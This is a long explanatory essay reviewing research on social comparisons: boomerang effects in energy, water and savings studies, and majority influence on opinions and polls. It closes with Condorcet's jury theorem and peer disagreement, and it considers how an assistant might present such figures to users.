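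A wider gap doesn't show whether Norwegians became less happy on average, since richer people may have gained as poorer people lost. Some of the effect may also have come from knowing that others could look you up, which wouldn't apply to a private chat. Still, the result suggests that accurate information about rank can be pleasant for people near the top and painful for those near the bottom. A household that learns it uses a lot of gas can turn the heating down that evening, but people who learn that they earn less than most of their neighbours usually can't change that soon.

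## When does a comparison push people the wrong way?

People who learn from a comparison that they are doing better than most may conclude that they can make less effort. A household that discovers it uses less electricity than its neighbours might stop bothering to switch things off, so a letter meant to save energy would increase its consumption.

The best-known evidence for this boomerang effect comes from an experiment by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, who left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California (*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, 2007). Opower's founders later built their energy reports on the same principles.

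### The messages in San Marcos

The local electricity company refused to share its customers' data, as Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) recall in a retrospective with the same title. So the researchers picked homes with meters visible from the street and took two readings within a fortnight to work out each household's daily use. The average was about 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and they classed households above it as heavy users and those below it as light users.

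The researchers then left a message on each household's door. On it they had handwritten the household's daily electricity use and the average for households in the neighbourhood over the same period. Printed tips suggested, for example, using fans instead of air conditioning. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a face, happy for light users and sad for heavy users, which added an injunctive norm to the descriptive one. They left every household a second message a week later and read the meters for the last time three weeks after that.

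| Households | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Change in the first week | Change in the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | Comparison alone | 21.47 | −1.22 | −1.03* |
| Heavy users | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | −1.72 | −1.23 |
| Light users | Comparison alone | 10.38 | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Light users | Comparison and happy face | 10.34 | +0.24* | +0.10* |

*Not statistically significant. Both changes are from before the first message. The last column leaves out 41 households that crossed the average.

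Among the households that got the comparison alone, the increases almost cancelled out the cuts. There were more light users (79) than heavy ones (64), and the group saved only about 0.05 kWh per household a day.

Schultz and colleagues think the average acts as a "magnet" that draws people from above and below. They see the same danger in campaigns against student drinking. If a university announces that most students have four or fewer drinks at a party, students who don't drink may conclude that they are unusual. They also cite estimates that between a fifth and nearly half of students underestimate how much their peers drink. Those students would learn from accurate figures that their peers drink more than they thought.

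### Would the light users have used more anyway?

Suppose a family normally uses 12 kWh a day but averages only 9 during the researchers' first readings because it is away for a few days. When the family comes home, its use returns to 12, regardless of any message the researchers hang on its door. Any group of households with low readings will include some that used unusually little that fortnight, so the group's average tends to rise at the next reading. The average of a group with high readings tends to fall for the same reason. This is regression to the mean, and Yu and Chen (2015) warn in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* that most social psychologists pay too little attention to it.

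The San Marcos figures fit regression to the mean well. Among households that got the comparison alone, light users started 4.7 kWh below the average and heavy users started 6.4 kWh above it, and both groups moved 19% of the way towards it. If households' use in one period had a correlation of about 0.8 with their use in the next, regression to the mean would have produced both changes even if nobody had read the messages. With a correlation of 0.9, it would have produced about half of each change. But a message that drew everyone towards the average would produce the same pattern. Every household got the comparison, so there is no untreated group to distinguish the two explanations.

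Because the faces were assigned randomly, regression to the mean should have raised use equally among light users with and without a happy face. It therefore can't explain why one group rose by 0.89 kWh and the other by 0.24, but chance might. Schultz and colleagues don't report a test of this gap. Judging by their figures, it is about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2. In the next three weeks the gap grew to 0.88, about twice its standard error, which is borderline.

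Even a reliable gap would show only that light users who got a happy face used less electricity than light users who didn't. It wouldn't show that the comparison made anyone use more than they would have without it.

*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) repeated the design in two studies of students, one on eating fruit and one on unhealthy snacks, and added the missing control groups. Each study sorted students into those above and below the average, and a week later gave half of each group a comparison. The comparison did not change what students ate in either study, relative to students who got no message. This result makes regression to the mean a serious rival explanation for what happened in San Marcos, although a message about snacks might fail where one about electricity works.

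In their retrospective, Schultz and colleagues still presented the boomerang as one of the experiment's three key findings, and they didn't discuss this objection.

### Trials with untreated households

Larger trials have avoided the problem by comparing light users who got energy reports with light users who didn't. Allcott's trials of Opower's reports made this comparison and found no boomerang effect on average.

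Two other American trials had conflicting results. In Sacramento, the households that used the least electricity didn't increase their use, according to *Peer Comparisons Reduce Residential Energy Use*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At Puget Sound Energy, in Washington State, the lightest users increased theirs by an average of 3.4%, while the heaviest cut theirs by 6%. *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) lists a later version of this research among the studies that found no boomerang, so the increase may not have held up.

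Early results from an Austrian trial of emailed reports also suggested that light users had increased their consumption. But *Electronic Home Energy Reports among Eco-customers*, a later analysis of about 9,000 Austrian households that bought green electricity, found no significant change, either on average or after accounting for how far each household had been from its local average.

The best recent evidence for a boomerang comes from a shower experiment in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation* (Goette and Lim, 2026), with about 2,200 residents of four colleges at the National University of Singapore. Some bathrooms had a poster that ranked them against others in the same college by average water use per shower. Green marked the most economical quarter of bathrooms and red the least economical. Control bathrooms had a general poster about saving resources.

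The ranking reduced water use by 3.5% on average, or about 1.2 litres per shower. But residents cut their use by 3.9 litres in bathrooms near the heavy end of the ranking and increased it by 1.2 litres in those near the economical end. Goette and Lim used the control bathrooms to remove any drift towards the average, so regression to the mean shouldn't explain the pattern. The difference between the two ends has strong statistical support, though the increase at the economical end is less certain on its own.

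Residents' fixed rent covered water, so a longer shower cost them nothing, but they paid for air conditioning by the minute. A similar ranking of air-conditioning use had no detectable effect on heavy or light users. Goette and Lim suggest that people who watch a prepaid balance have already decided how much cooling they want. In an earlier air-conditioning study they cite, the lightest users cut back after a comparison, so comparisons don't reliably move light users in either direction.

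Some showers also had a light that changed from green to red as the person used more water. The light cut water use by 15.9% without comparing the person with anyone else, and its effect didn't differ significantly between bathrooms with low and high water use. Adding the ranking to the light saved almost no additional water. Where someone can usefully learn about their own behaviour, a comparison may not be worth the risk.

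### What people thought beforehand

None of these trials shows what households believed before they got the comparison. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Byrne, La Nauze and Martin, 2018) reports an electricity experiment that measured those beliefs. Heavy users tended to underestimate their use relative to others, and light users tended to overestimate it. After feedback, households that had overestimated their relative use consumed more, and so did light users.

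This suggests another way a boomerang can happen. A family that thinks it uses more energy than most may be trying to cut down. When it learns that it uses less than most, it no longer has that reason to cut down, so its use may rise even if it isn't trying to match its neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, Byrne, La Nauze and Martin (2014) reported that the increase among households that had overestimated their use was temporary, while those that had underestimated it took steps that saved energy in the long term.

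Goette and Lim also raise the possibility of moral licensing, in which people who learn that they have behaved well feel entitled to relax. If the economical residents felt that way, some might also have used more air conditioning, but Goette and Lim found no sign of this. The residents could also have been moving towards what others did. Relief, entitlement and conformity all lead to longer showers, so a ranking alone can't distinguish them.

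### Does approval prevent it?

Schultz and colleagues recommend adding a sign of approval for people who already do better than average. The main evidence that this helps is the happy face they tested, and it is borderline at best. In Allcott's trials, approval ratings made no significant difference to people who used fairly little energy, and Byrne and colleagues conclude that comparisons can cause boomerangs even when the programme adds approval or disapproval. In Singapore, the most economical bathrooms were marked in green, which most people would take as praise, but residents near the economical end still seem to have used more water.

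Approval also raises a problem of honesty. In San Marcos, a light user might reasonably have taken the smile as the neighbourhood's opinion, when it was only that of the researchers who drew it. Similarly, if an assistant tells a user who has 2 drinks a week that this is below average and adds "well done", the praise isn't evidence of what other people think. The assistant could instead say that drinking less is better for health, which the user can check.

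### Falling further behind

Comparisons can also backfire among people who are already doing worse than most. Beshears and colleagues found this at a manufacturing company with about 15,000 employees in the United States. The company offered a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary, and added its own money for most employees.

In the summer of 2008 the company wrote to employees who were saving little or nothing. Those who had never joined the plan got a form that let them start saving 6% of their pay by ticking a box. Members saving less than 6% got a similar form for raising their contribution to that level.

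A random third of the letters gave no information about coworkers. The rest gave the share of coworkers of a similar age who had already enrolled, or who were saving at least 6%, and included an invitation to join them. Half of these letters used a five-year age group, such as 20 to 24, and half used a ten-year one. The share enrolled ranged from 77% to 93%, depending on the age group.

The company had automatically enrolled its non-union workers unless they opted out, but union workers had to sign up themselves. Many of the union workers who had never joined had probably put it off, so Beshears and colleagues expected them to be the easiest to influence. Of the 343 who got the plain letter, 9.9% enrolled within about a month. Of the 696 who also read about their coworkers, 6.3% did. The information had no significant effect on average in the other three groups: non-union workers who had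 opted out, union low savers and non-union low savers.

These union workers were less likely to enrol when their letter showed a higher share of coworkers in the plan. Each extra percentage point lowered enrolment by an estimated 1.8 points. The size of that estimate can't be taken literally, because across the full range of figures in the letters it would imply a difference of 28 points, when fewer than 10% enrolled even without the comparison. The estimate also depends mostly on differences between the five-year and ten-year figures. Its direction still counts against one possible explanation of why the comparison discouraged these workers, which is that they had expected even more of their coworkers to be saving and felt less need to start when they learned the real figure.

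Beshears and colleagues think the comparison discouraged the workers. The drop in enrolment came from union workers who earned less than the company's median in their state. The comparison's effect on enrolment was 5.2 points worse for them than for better-paid union workers, who if anything enrolled slightly more after seeing it. A low-paid worker who reads that nine in ten coworkers are saving may feel poorer than the others and give up.

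A distant target may have added to this. Among union workers already in the plan, those saving 2% of their pay or less responded worse to the comparison than those saving 3% to 5%, who were closer to the 6% on the form. Non-union workers showed the reverse pattern, so a distant target doesn't discourage everyone.

Beshears and colleagues also considered whether reactance explained the result, since union members might have mistrusted the company and resented the pressure. But the plain letter urged them to save too, and labour relations weren't particularly strained. The response also didn't depend on how many of the coworkers in the comparison belonged to a union, which makes it less likely that union members simply didn't want to imitate non-union staff.

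Discouragement is therefore the best available explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference by pay was significant only at a looser threshold than usual, and Beshears and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test why people responded as they did. If discouragement is the right explanation, a comparison is riskiest for people who are far behind and can't easily catch up. A user with no savings who asks an assistant about pensions could be in that position.

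Identity may matter more in other cases. Schultz and colleagues' retrospective describes Costa and Kahn's re-analysis of Opower data. Electricity use rose after the comparison letters among politically conservative households that already used more than their neighbours, gave nothing to environmental groups and didn't pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues presume that these households saw saving energy as something another group did, and wanted to distance themselves from it.

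### Leaving it to others

People sometimes do less when they learn that others are doing enough, which economists call free riding. Allen, Mahumane and colleagues (2024) studied this in Mozambique during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Correcting misperceptions about support for social distancing to combat COVID-19*. They randomly selected some of the people who had underestimated their community's support for social distancing and told them how high it really was.

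Experts had predicted that learning of the high support would lead people to distance more. On average it made almost no difference, but the effect depended on the number of cases nearby. Where there were few cases, people who learned of the high support distanced less, and where there were many, they distanced more. Allen and colleagues had expected this split. If your neighbours are being careful, you run less risk by going out, which encourages free riding. But their caution also suggests that the disease is more infectious than you thought, which matters more when many people around you have it.

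Free riding is only possible when people share a benefit. It can't explain a boomerang effect in drinking, because nobody can rely on others to drink less for them. But a user who is thinking of giving blood might decide they aren't needed if an assistant tells them that plenty of people already donate.

### Why the guess matters

Two explanations of the same comparison can predict opposite results. In an imaginary example, someone has 2 drinks a week, guesses that the average is 8, and learns that it is 4.

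If people move towards the real average, this person will drink more, because the average is 4 and they drink 2. If people respond to having their guess corrected, this person will drink less, because others drink half as much as they thought. In the table, "pull towards the average" means that people close a tenth of the gap between their own drinking and the real average. "Response to the correction" means that they change their drinking by a tenth of the difference between the real average and their guess.

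| Drinks a week now | Guess at the average | Real average | Pull towards the average predicts | Response to the correction predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

A researcher who doesn't ask for guesses can't tell the two light drinkers apart. If most light drinkers in a study had guessed 1, both explanations would predict a similar small increase, and the researcher might conclude that the average had drawn them toward it. If half had guessed 1 and half had guessed 8, and they were responding to the correction, their changes would nearly cancel out and the comparison would seem to have no effect. The light drinker who guessed 8 and the heavy drinker who guessed 3 are the informative cases, because the two explanations predict opposite changes for them.

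The researcher has to ask people for their guess before revealing the figure, since people who know the answer may misremember what they used to think. The control group should answer the same question, in case thinking about other people's drinking is enough to change one's own. Even then, people who guess 8 may differ from people who guess 1 in other ways, such as how much their friends drink. Beshears and colleagues partly solved this by randomly choosing between a five-year and a ten-year age group, which let them show similar people different figures that were both true.

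An assistant can ask for a guess more easily than a utility can, because the user is already there to answer. If a light drinker guesses that others have 8 drinks, the real figure is more likely to reassure them that they needn't keep up. If they guess 1, the assistant has some warning that the real figure could make heavier drinking seem normal.

### Wrong by whose standard?

Schultz and colleagues call the light users' extra consumption "destructive" because their aim was to save energy. But some of those households might have been sitting in the heat to keep their bills down, and a pensioner who learns that the neighbours use far more electricity may sensibly decide to run a fan. The union workers who didn't enrol did lose money from their employer. But typical employees at the company already had a separate pension, and workers in this group earned about $38,000 a year on average. Waiting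 could have been right for someone with expensive debts.

With drinking, the assistant can use the user's own goal to judge which direction is wrong. If someone has asked for help cutting down and a comparison leads them to drink more, the comparison has failed by their own standard. If they have only mentioned their drinking, the assistant can still point out a risk to their health, but how much they want to drink is up to them.

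Compulsory voting has no such standard. A user who favours it and learns that only one in five adults agrees might drop the idea, hold it more firmly or carry on as before. An AI company that counted holding it more firmly as a boomerang would be assuming that users ought to move towards the majority. An assistant should not set that goal on a contested question.

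## Do people change their opinions when they learn what the majority thinks?

A user who favours compulsory voting might change their mind if they learn that only one in five adults agrees. They might treat the poll as evidence against the policy, reasoning that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Psychologists call this informational influence. Or they might want to fit in, which is called normative influence.

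An assistant that tells a user about a poll informs them if they treat the result as evidence about the policy, but pressures them if they change their opinion only to fit in. Whether a poll is good evidence about a policy is a separate question.

When people learn what the majority thinks, it's hard to tell whether they change their opinions or only what they say in public to fit in. Researchers therefore often ask for opinions anonymously. But Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein (2018) point out in *Social Influences on Policy Preferences* that people can feel ashamed of breaking with a norm, so public opinion may influence them even when nobody else will know what they think.

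### Imagined majorities

Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein ran three online experiments. In the first, 412 people gave their opinions on six policies. A random half were asked to assume that most Americans supported all six, and the rest that most Americans opposed them. One policy would register new drivers as organ donors unless they objected. Of the people who assumed that most Americans supported it, 56% supported it themselves, compared with 43% of those who assumed that most Americans opposed it.

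The gap was 10 percentage points for a campaign informing people that they can change their gender, and 8 points each for automatic enrolment in green electricity and in a pension. The imagined majority made almost no difference to opinions on making women hear the fetus's heartbeat before an abortion or on giving wives their husbands' surnames by default.

Everyone in the experiment imagined one majority or the other, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of two opposite messages. A single message would presumably have less effect. If the two messages were equally powerful, each would have moved support for the organ donor policy by about 6.5 points.

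Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein suspected that people have firmer convictions about abortion and surnames than about pensions. For their second experiment, they asked 428 people how strongly they felt about various public education campaigns and how closely their position was tied to their core values. They then asked 804 other people whether they supported the two campaigns with the highest scores and the two with the lowest. This time they presented the imagined majority as a survey result with a chart, showing either 81% in favour and 15% against or the reverse.

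| Campaign | Strength of feeling (1 to 5) | Support if 81% are in favour | Support if 81% are against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against having abortions | 3.74 | 30% | 27% |
| Against discrimination by sexual orientation | 3.60 | 80% | 72% |
| For buying fuel-efficient cars | 2.89 | 73% | 62% |
| Against overeating | 2.84 | 75% | 58% |

The imagined majority affected opinions most on overeating and least on abortion, as the researchers expected. But when they scored support from 1 to 5 instead of counting supporters, the imagined majority moved opinions on discrimination and on fuel-efficient cars by the same amount, 0.32 points. The overall difference between strongly and weakly felt subjects narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people with firm views on discrimination may still follow public opinion because they know that norms have been changing. The experiment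 used ratings of how strongly people in general feel about each subject, so it can't show whether the individuals with the firmest convictions moved least.

The third experiment, with 533 people, was about smoking. Support for graphic warnings on cigarette packets was 79% when people imagined that a majority supported them and 67% when they imagined that a majority opposed them. For a total ban on cigarettes, the figures were 59% and 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

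The ban also produced their clearest sign of reactance. Among participants who thought the government should prevent people from hurting themselves, even by force, 91% supported the ban when most Americans supposedly opposed it, and 79% when most supposedly supported it. This comparison involved only about 110 people. The imagined majority made no significant difference to those who thought the government should not use force, though their convictions were presumably just as firm. Among the roughly 40 people with no view either way, support followed the majority, at 75% when most Americans supposedly supported the ban and 43% when most supposedly opposed it.

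The only other hint of reactance came from moderates, who were less likely to support the heartbeat rule if they imagined that most Americans supported it (23%, compared with 38%). The difference was only marginally significant, and Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein had no explanation for it. They had predicted that liberals and conservatives would react against a majority that disagreed with them about abortion, but neither group did.

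The paper describes many of its effects as small and some of its conclusions as tentative. Imagining a majority may also affect people differently from learning about a real one. Some participants might have found it hard to imagine that most Americans opposed something popular, and others might have played along without changing their own opinions.

### Weak opinions and real polls

*Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (Rothschild and Malhotra, 2014) used more believable information about the majority and measured each person's opinion beforehand. It asked 234 Americans how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to vote for three policies: more free trade agreements, fewer troops in Afghanistan and public funding of elections. After some unrelated questions, participants saw a figure for public support that supposedly came from the best available polls, then answered the policy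 questions again. The researchers had actually picked the figure at random from between 20% and 80%, which they revealed at the end.

People who saw that 80% supported a policy were about 8 points more likely to vote for it than people who saw that 20% did. At that rate, if a user thought that 40% of adults supported compulsory voting and then learned that only 20% did, their likelihood of voting for it would fall by less than 3 points.

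Rothschild and Malhotra's estimates imply that the effect depends heavily on a person's initial opinion. Seeing 80% support instead of 20% would add about 19 points for someone who started at 50, and nothing for someone who started at 0 or 100. The scale may explain part of this, since a person already at 100 can't go any higher. The effect also varied by policy. It was largest for free trade, at 13.5 points, and wasn't statistically significant for either of the other policies alone. Free trade didn't divide the parties as the other policies did, and more people were undecided about it.

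Genuine poll results had less effect in a Norwegian experiment from late 2015 (Arnesen, *The problem of feedback loops*, 2018). Participants said whether measles vaccination should be compulsory for children and whether Norway should accept more Syrian refugees. Some first saw how earlier participants had answered. About nine in ten supported compulsory vaccination and six in ten supported accepting more refugees, whether or not they had seen those results.

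Many Norwegians may already have had firm views on refugees, because the subject dominated the news at the time. On vaccination, people who changed their estimate of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority view. That fits the idea that a poll influences people more when it corrects their guess about what others think, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

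### Polls before elections

Most research on polls and opinion is about elections. A bandwagon effect is a shift towards the candidate or party that is ahead, and an underdog effect is a shift towards one that is behind.

*The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021) provides some of the broadest evidence, from ten experiments in six countries. Participants followed a simulated election campaign and then voted, and the researchers randomly decided who could see polls. *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it* (The Conversation, 2024), which appears to describe the same research, reports that people who saw polls were no more likely to support the leading party.

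Some experiments did find a bandwagon effect. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among political organisations. Votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants could see polls.

Voters may care more about whether a party is gaining support than about whether it is ahead. *How do opinion polls affect voters?*, by Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, reports a Danish survey experiment in which people moved towards a party whose support was rising and, less strongly, away from one whose support was falling. The experiment found no underdog effect. If opinions on policies work the same way, telling a user who favours compulsory voting that "support has risen from 12% to 20%" might encourage them, while telling them that "only 20% support it" might discourage them,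 even though both statements could be true.

The average effect can also be near zero because people move in opposite directions, as *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) notes. In its surveys of 1,001 people, respondents underestimated a poll's effect on them if it had weakened their existing view, but not if it had strengthened that view. An AI company therefore couldn't rely on users to report whether a comparison had swayed them.

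### A room full of opponents

A poll shows how many people disagree with you but not their arguments. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) tried to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of facing the people who make them.

The researchers chose a subject that students at Pennsylvania State University cared about. In 2011 the university fired Joe Paterno, its revered football coach, after police arrested one of his former assistants for sexually abusing children. In 2013, 34 students each discussed the firing for at least half an hour with two to four people who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against whatever position the student took. Another 24 students only read the same facts and a summary of the arguments.

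In a secret ballot after the discussion, 38% of the students who took part had changed sides, compared with 8% of those who only read. Mallinson and Hatemi also used video recordings to judge whether students changed position out loud. They report that 33% changed both out loud and on the ballot, 10% only out loud, and 10% only on the ballot. They attribute a change only out loud to the wish to be liked, a change only on the ballot to the wish to be right, and a change in both to a mixture of the two. These percentages fit a total of 30 students, so each 10% would be three people.

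The discussion may also have been more persuasive than the written summary because people in a room can answer your objections. So we can't attribute the whole gap between 38% and 8% to social pressure. The gap is also less reliable than it looks, because 16 of the 34 students took part in a pilot without random assignment. Without those students, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

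About ten students said afterwards, without being asked, that they had felt they had to hold and defend their position. Six of them changed their minds anyway, so a user who sounds defensive isn't necessarily moving away from the majority. The study is little help in predicting who will change their mind. In their abstract, Mallinson and Hatemi describe the students who changed as more conservative, but their tables show that these students were less conservative than the others.

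### When people have already made up their minds

Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein asked participants about their own views, such as whether abortion is morally wrong, before asking for their opinions on the policies. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made participants more resistant to the majority. In *The effects of majority versus minority source status on persuasion*, Javier Horcajo, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol studied the effect of thinking first.

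Ohio State University's *People reject popular opinions if they already hold opposing views, study finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which students in Spain heard either strong or weak arguments in favour of an unfamiliar company where they might do an internship. A strong argument was that its workers liked their flexible hours, and a weak one was that it had an attractive logo. After the students wrote down their thoughts about the company, half were told that 86% of other students supposedly supported it, and half were told that 14% did.

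Students who had heard the weak arguments mostly thought badly of the company. They were more confident in their criticisms if they believed that 86% of students disagreed with them than if they believed that most agreed. Petty suggests that people feel their thinking must be good if they can find flaws in something most others accept.

Petty says that learning of wide support can also make people more confident in favourable thoughts if they have already heard strong arguments, so the effect isn't simple defiance. It also doesn't require a long-held conviction, since the students had only just heard of the company. But every student heard one figure or the other, so we can't tell from the experiment whether disagreement raised their confidence or agreement lowered it.

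An assistant could therefore affect a user's response by choosing when to mention a poll. If it gives the figure at the start, a user who hasn't thought much about compulsory voting may go along with the majority. A user who has already spent several messages finding flaws in the case against compulsory voting may become more confident when they learn that most people disagree with them.

### Why the group decides the direction

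The effect also depends on who the majority are. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) found that when people were told a majority group disagreed with them, only those who considered the group relevant to their own identity moved towards its position.

People may even move away from the majority view of a group they oppose. *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts* (Rand and Yoeli, 2024) reports three experiments run in 2022 with Americans who preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump as president. Some participants read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters in a recent study had said they would never wear masks indoors. In all three experiments, these participants planned to wear masks more often than participants who had read nothing about other people. The effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.22 standard deviations.

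The first experiment, with 1,583 people, also tested the same statement about Biden supporters and about Americans in general. Neither version had a significant effect, perhaps because participants didn't believe it. The researchers had picked ten people who gave the impression they wanted. Afterwards, they told participants that most people in the earlier study still planned to wear masks at least sometimes.

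Rand and Yoeli think that when a subject divides two groups, people treat the other group's behaviour as a clue to what their own group disapproves of. In their third experiment, 41% of Biden supporters who read about Trump supporters expected other Biden supporters, friends and family to disapprove at least slightly if they went without a mask, compared with 31% of those who read nothing. The researchers estimated that this expectation accounted for 44% of the effect on planned mask-wearing. But participants answered the questions about disapproval after stating their own plans, so some may have adjusted their answers to match.

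If this explanation is right, the Biden supporters were conforming to their own side. Rand and Yoeli distinguish this from reactance, because nobody had urged participants to stop wearing masks. Strong Democrats also didn't respond more than weaker ones, though you might expect them to if dislike of the other side caused the effect.

If the explanation is right, people should also follow their opponents on subjects that don't divide them. To test this, Rand and Yoeli offered people 30 cents if a virtual coin landed on heads. The first flip always came up tails, so any report of heads was false. Among Biden supporters, 13.3% reported heads, compared with 19.6% when they first read that 9 out of 10 Trump supporters had done so. But Trump supporters didn't respond to the equivalent message about Biden supporters, and reporting a coin flip for money differs from planning to wear a mask in many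 ways besides politics.

People may rarely move away from a group's views. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, concludes that experiments have not reliably found people moving away from sources they dislike or whose opinions are far from their own. Even with masks, which had become a symbol of party loyalty in the United States, *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people wore them more if many others in their area did, and less if few did.

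If a user gives their opinion on compulsory voting, an assistant might be able to say truthfully that most adults disagree, that most supporters of the user's own party disagree, or that most supporters of the rival party disagree. The figure for their own party is probably the most likely to make them reconsider, while the figure for the rival party might make them more confident in their view.

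### From a survey to a chat

Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein, Rothschild and Malhotra, and Rand and Yoeli all presented the majority's view in an online survey. Their results may carry over to an assistant that mentions one figure and moves on, but none tested a chatbot. An assistant that argues for the majority's view would be more like the opponents in Mallinson and Hatemi's discussions, although the user wouldn't face a group of fellow students. The researchers mostly measured opinions within minutes, so any change might not have lasted.

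| Response | Who tends to respond this way | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the majority | People with weak opinions on a policy | Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein and Rothschild and Malhotra both found this, but the average effects were modest |
| Move towards the majority | People who identify with the group | Wood and colleagues found this for groups that mattered to people's identity |
| Move towards the majority | People who face several opponents in a discussion | Mallinson and Hatemi found a large effect, but with only 58 students |
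| Stay put | People with firm convictions, for example about abortion | Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein found little or no movement, though people did move on discrimination |
| Stay put | People who see a real poll on a widely debated subject | Arnesen reports this for two subjects in Norway |
| Grow more confident in their own view | People who have already found flaws in what the majority supports | Horcajo and colleagues found this among students judging an unfamiliar company |
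| Move away from the majority | People who learn what most of a rival group does on a divisive subject | Rand and Yoeli found this three times, but only for plans to wear masks |
| Move away from the majority | Some people with firm convictions | Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein found one fairly clear case, among supporters of a smoking ban |

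## Is the majority's disagreement a reason to change your mind?

A user who learns that most people disagree with them may have good reason to change their mind, but that depends partly on whether a view's popularity is evidence that it's right. If it isn't, a poll on compulsory voting gives them no reason to change their view of it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. A group votes on two answers, one of which is correct. Everyone has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. The votes are also independent, so whether one person is right doesn't affect the chance that the next one is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be correct as the group grows, and the probability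 approaches 100%.

Suppose 1,000 people are each right 52% of the time. On average, 520 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 16 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48). For the majority to be wrong, the number has to fall about 20 below its average, or 1.3 standard deviations. That happens about 10% of the time, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, if each person is right only 48% of the time, the majority is right only about 10% of the time.

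Suppose a poll of these people splits 600 to 400. If the 600 are right, the probability of exactly those votes is 0.52⁶⁰⁰ × 0.48⁴⁰⁰. If they are wrong, it is 0.48⁶⁰⁰ × 0.52⁴⁰⁰. In the ratio of the first to the second, 400 votes on each side cancel out, leaving (0.52 ÷ 0.48)²⁰⁰, or about 9 million. So someone who began with no idea which answer was right should now give odds of about 9 million to 1 that the majority is right.

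A 600 to 400 poll shouldn't make anyone that sure of anything. The split also suggests that the assumptions are false, because if they were true, 600 correct votes would be five standard deviations above the average, which would happen less than once in a million polls.

### Ten newspapers

The least realistic assumption is that people's votes are independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may still have relied on the same evidence or learned to think about the question in the same way. If that evidence is wrong, it misleads many of them at once.

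The 1,000 people might each take their view from one of ten newspapers with 100 readers each. If six newspapers favour one answer and four favour the other, the poll still splits 600 to 400, but it contains only ten independent opinions, and the majority leads by two.

| Independent voices | Chance that each is right | Calculation | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 52% | (0.52 ÷ 0.48)²⁰⁰ | 9 million to 1 |
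| 1,000 people | 48% | (0.48 ÷ 0.52)²⁰⁰ | 1 to 9 million |
| 10 newspapers | 52% | (0.52 ÷ 0.48)² | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 newspapers | 70% | (0.70 ÷ 0.30)² | 5.4 to 1 |

The same poll can therefore be overwhelming evidence for the majority's answer, overwhelming evidence against it, or hardly any evidence. Which of these applies depends on how people came to their views, and a poll doesn't record that.

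A newer theorem in the encyclopedia's article allows for shared evidence. It assumes that the evidence helps people more often than it misleads them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better, but even an enormous group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence points to the right answer on 70% of questions and the wrong one on the rest, a majority of millions will be right about 70% of the time.

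The same question arises with an old argument for the existence of God, that nearly everyone believes in him. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, thinks the argument deserves more respect than it gets, since we rely on other people's beliefs all the time. If you think the recycling goes out tomorrow but see that all your neighbours have put theirs out today, you should change your mind. If you and nine others do a difficult sum, and the other nine all get 138 while you get something else, you should probably accept 138, even if you are the best of the ten at arithmetic. It's more likely that you made a mistake than that all nine made the same one.

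But if eight of the nine copied the ninth, their agreement counts for no more than the ninth person's answer alone. Kelly concludes that a belief's popularity is evidence for it only if the best explanation of that popularity involves the belief being true. He considers the lack of independence the best objection to the argument about God, because most believers learned their religion from other people. He replies that isolated societies arrived at similar beliefs, and that many people keep their faith after having the chance to give it up.

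### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers have mostly argued about a simpler case, in which two people with the same evidence disagree. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the "equal weight view". You count someone as your peer on a question if, before working it out, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. On this view, if you then disagree, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are.

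Elga imagines that you and a friend judge the winners of a series of horse races by eye, and that you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Suppose that each time you disagreed, you were entitled to be 70% confident that your friend had made the mistake. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you were much the better judge without ever having checked a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that you weren't entitled to that 70% confidence. He accepts, citing Condorcet's reasoning, that if 99 peers have assessed a question independently and disagree with you, their judgment should far outweigh yours.

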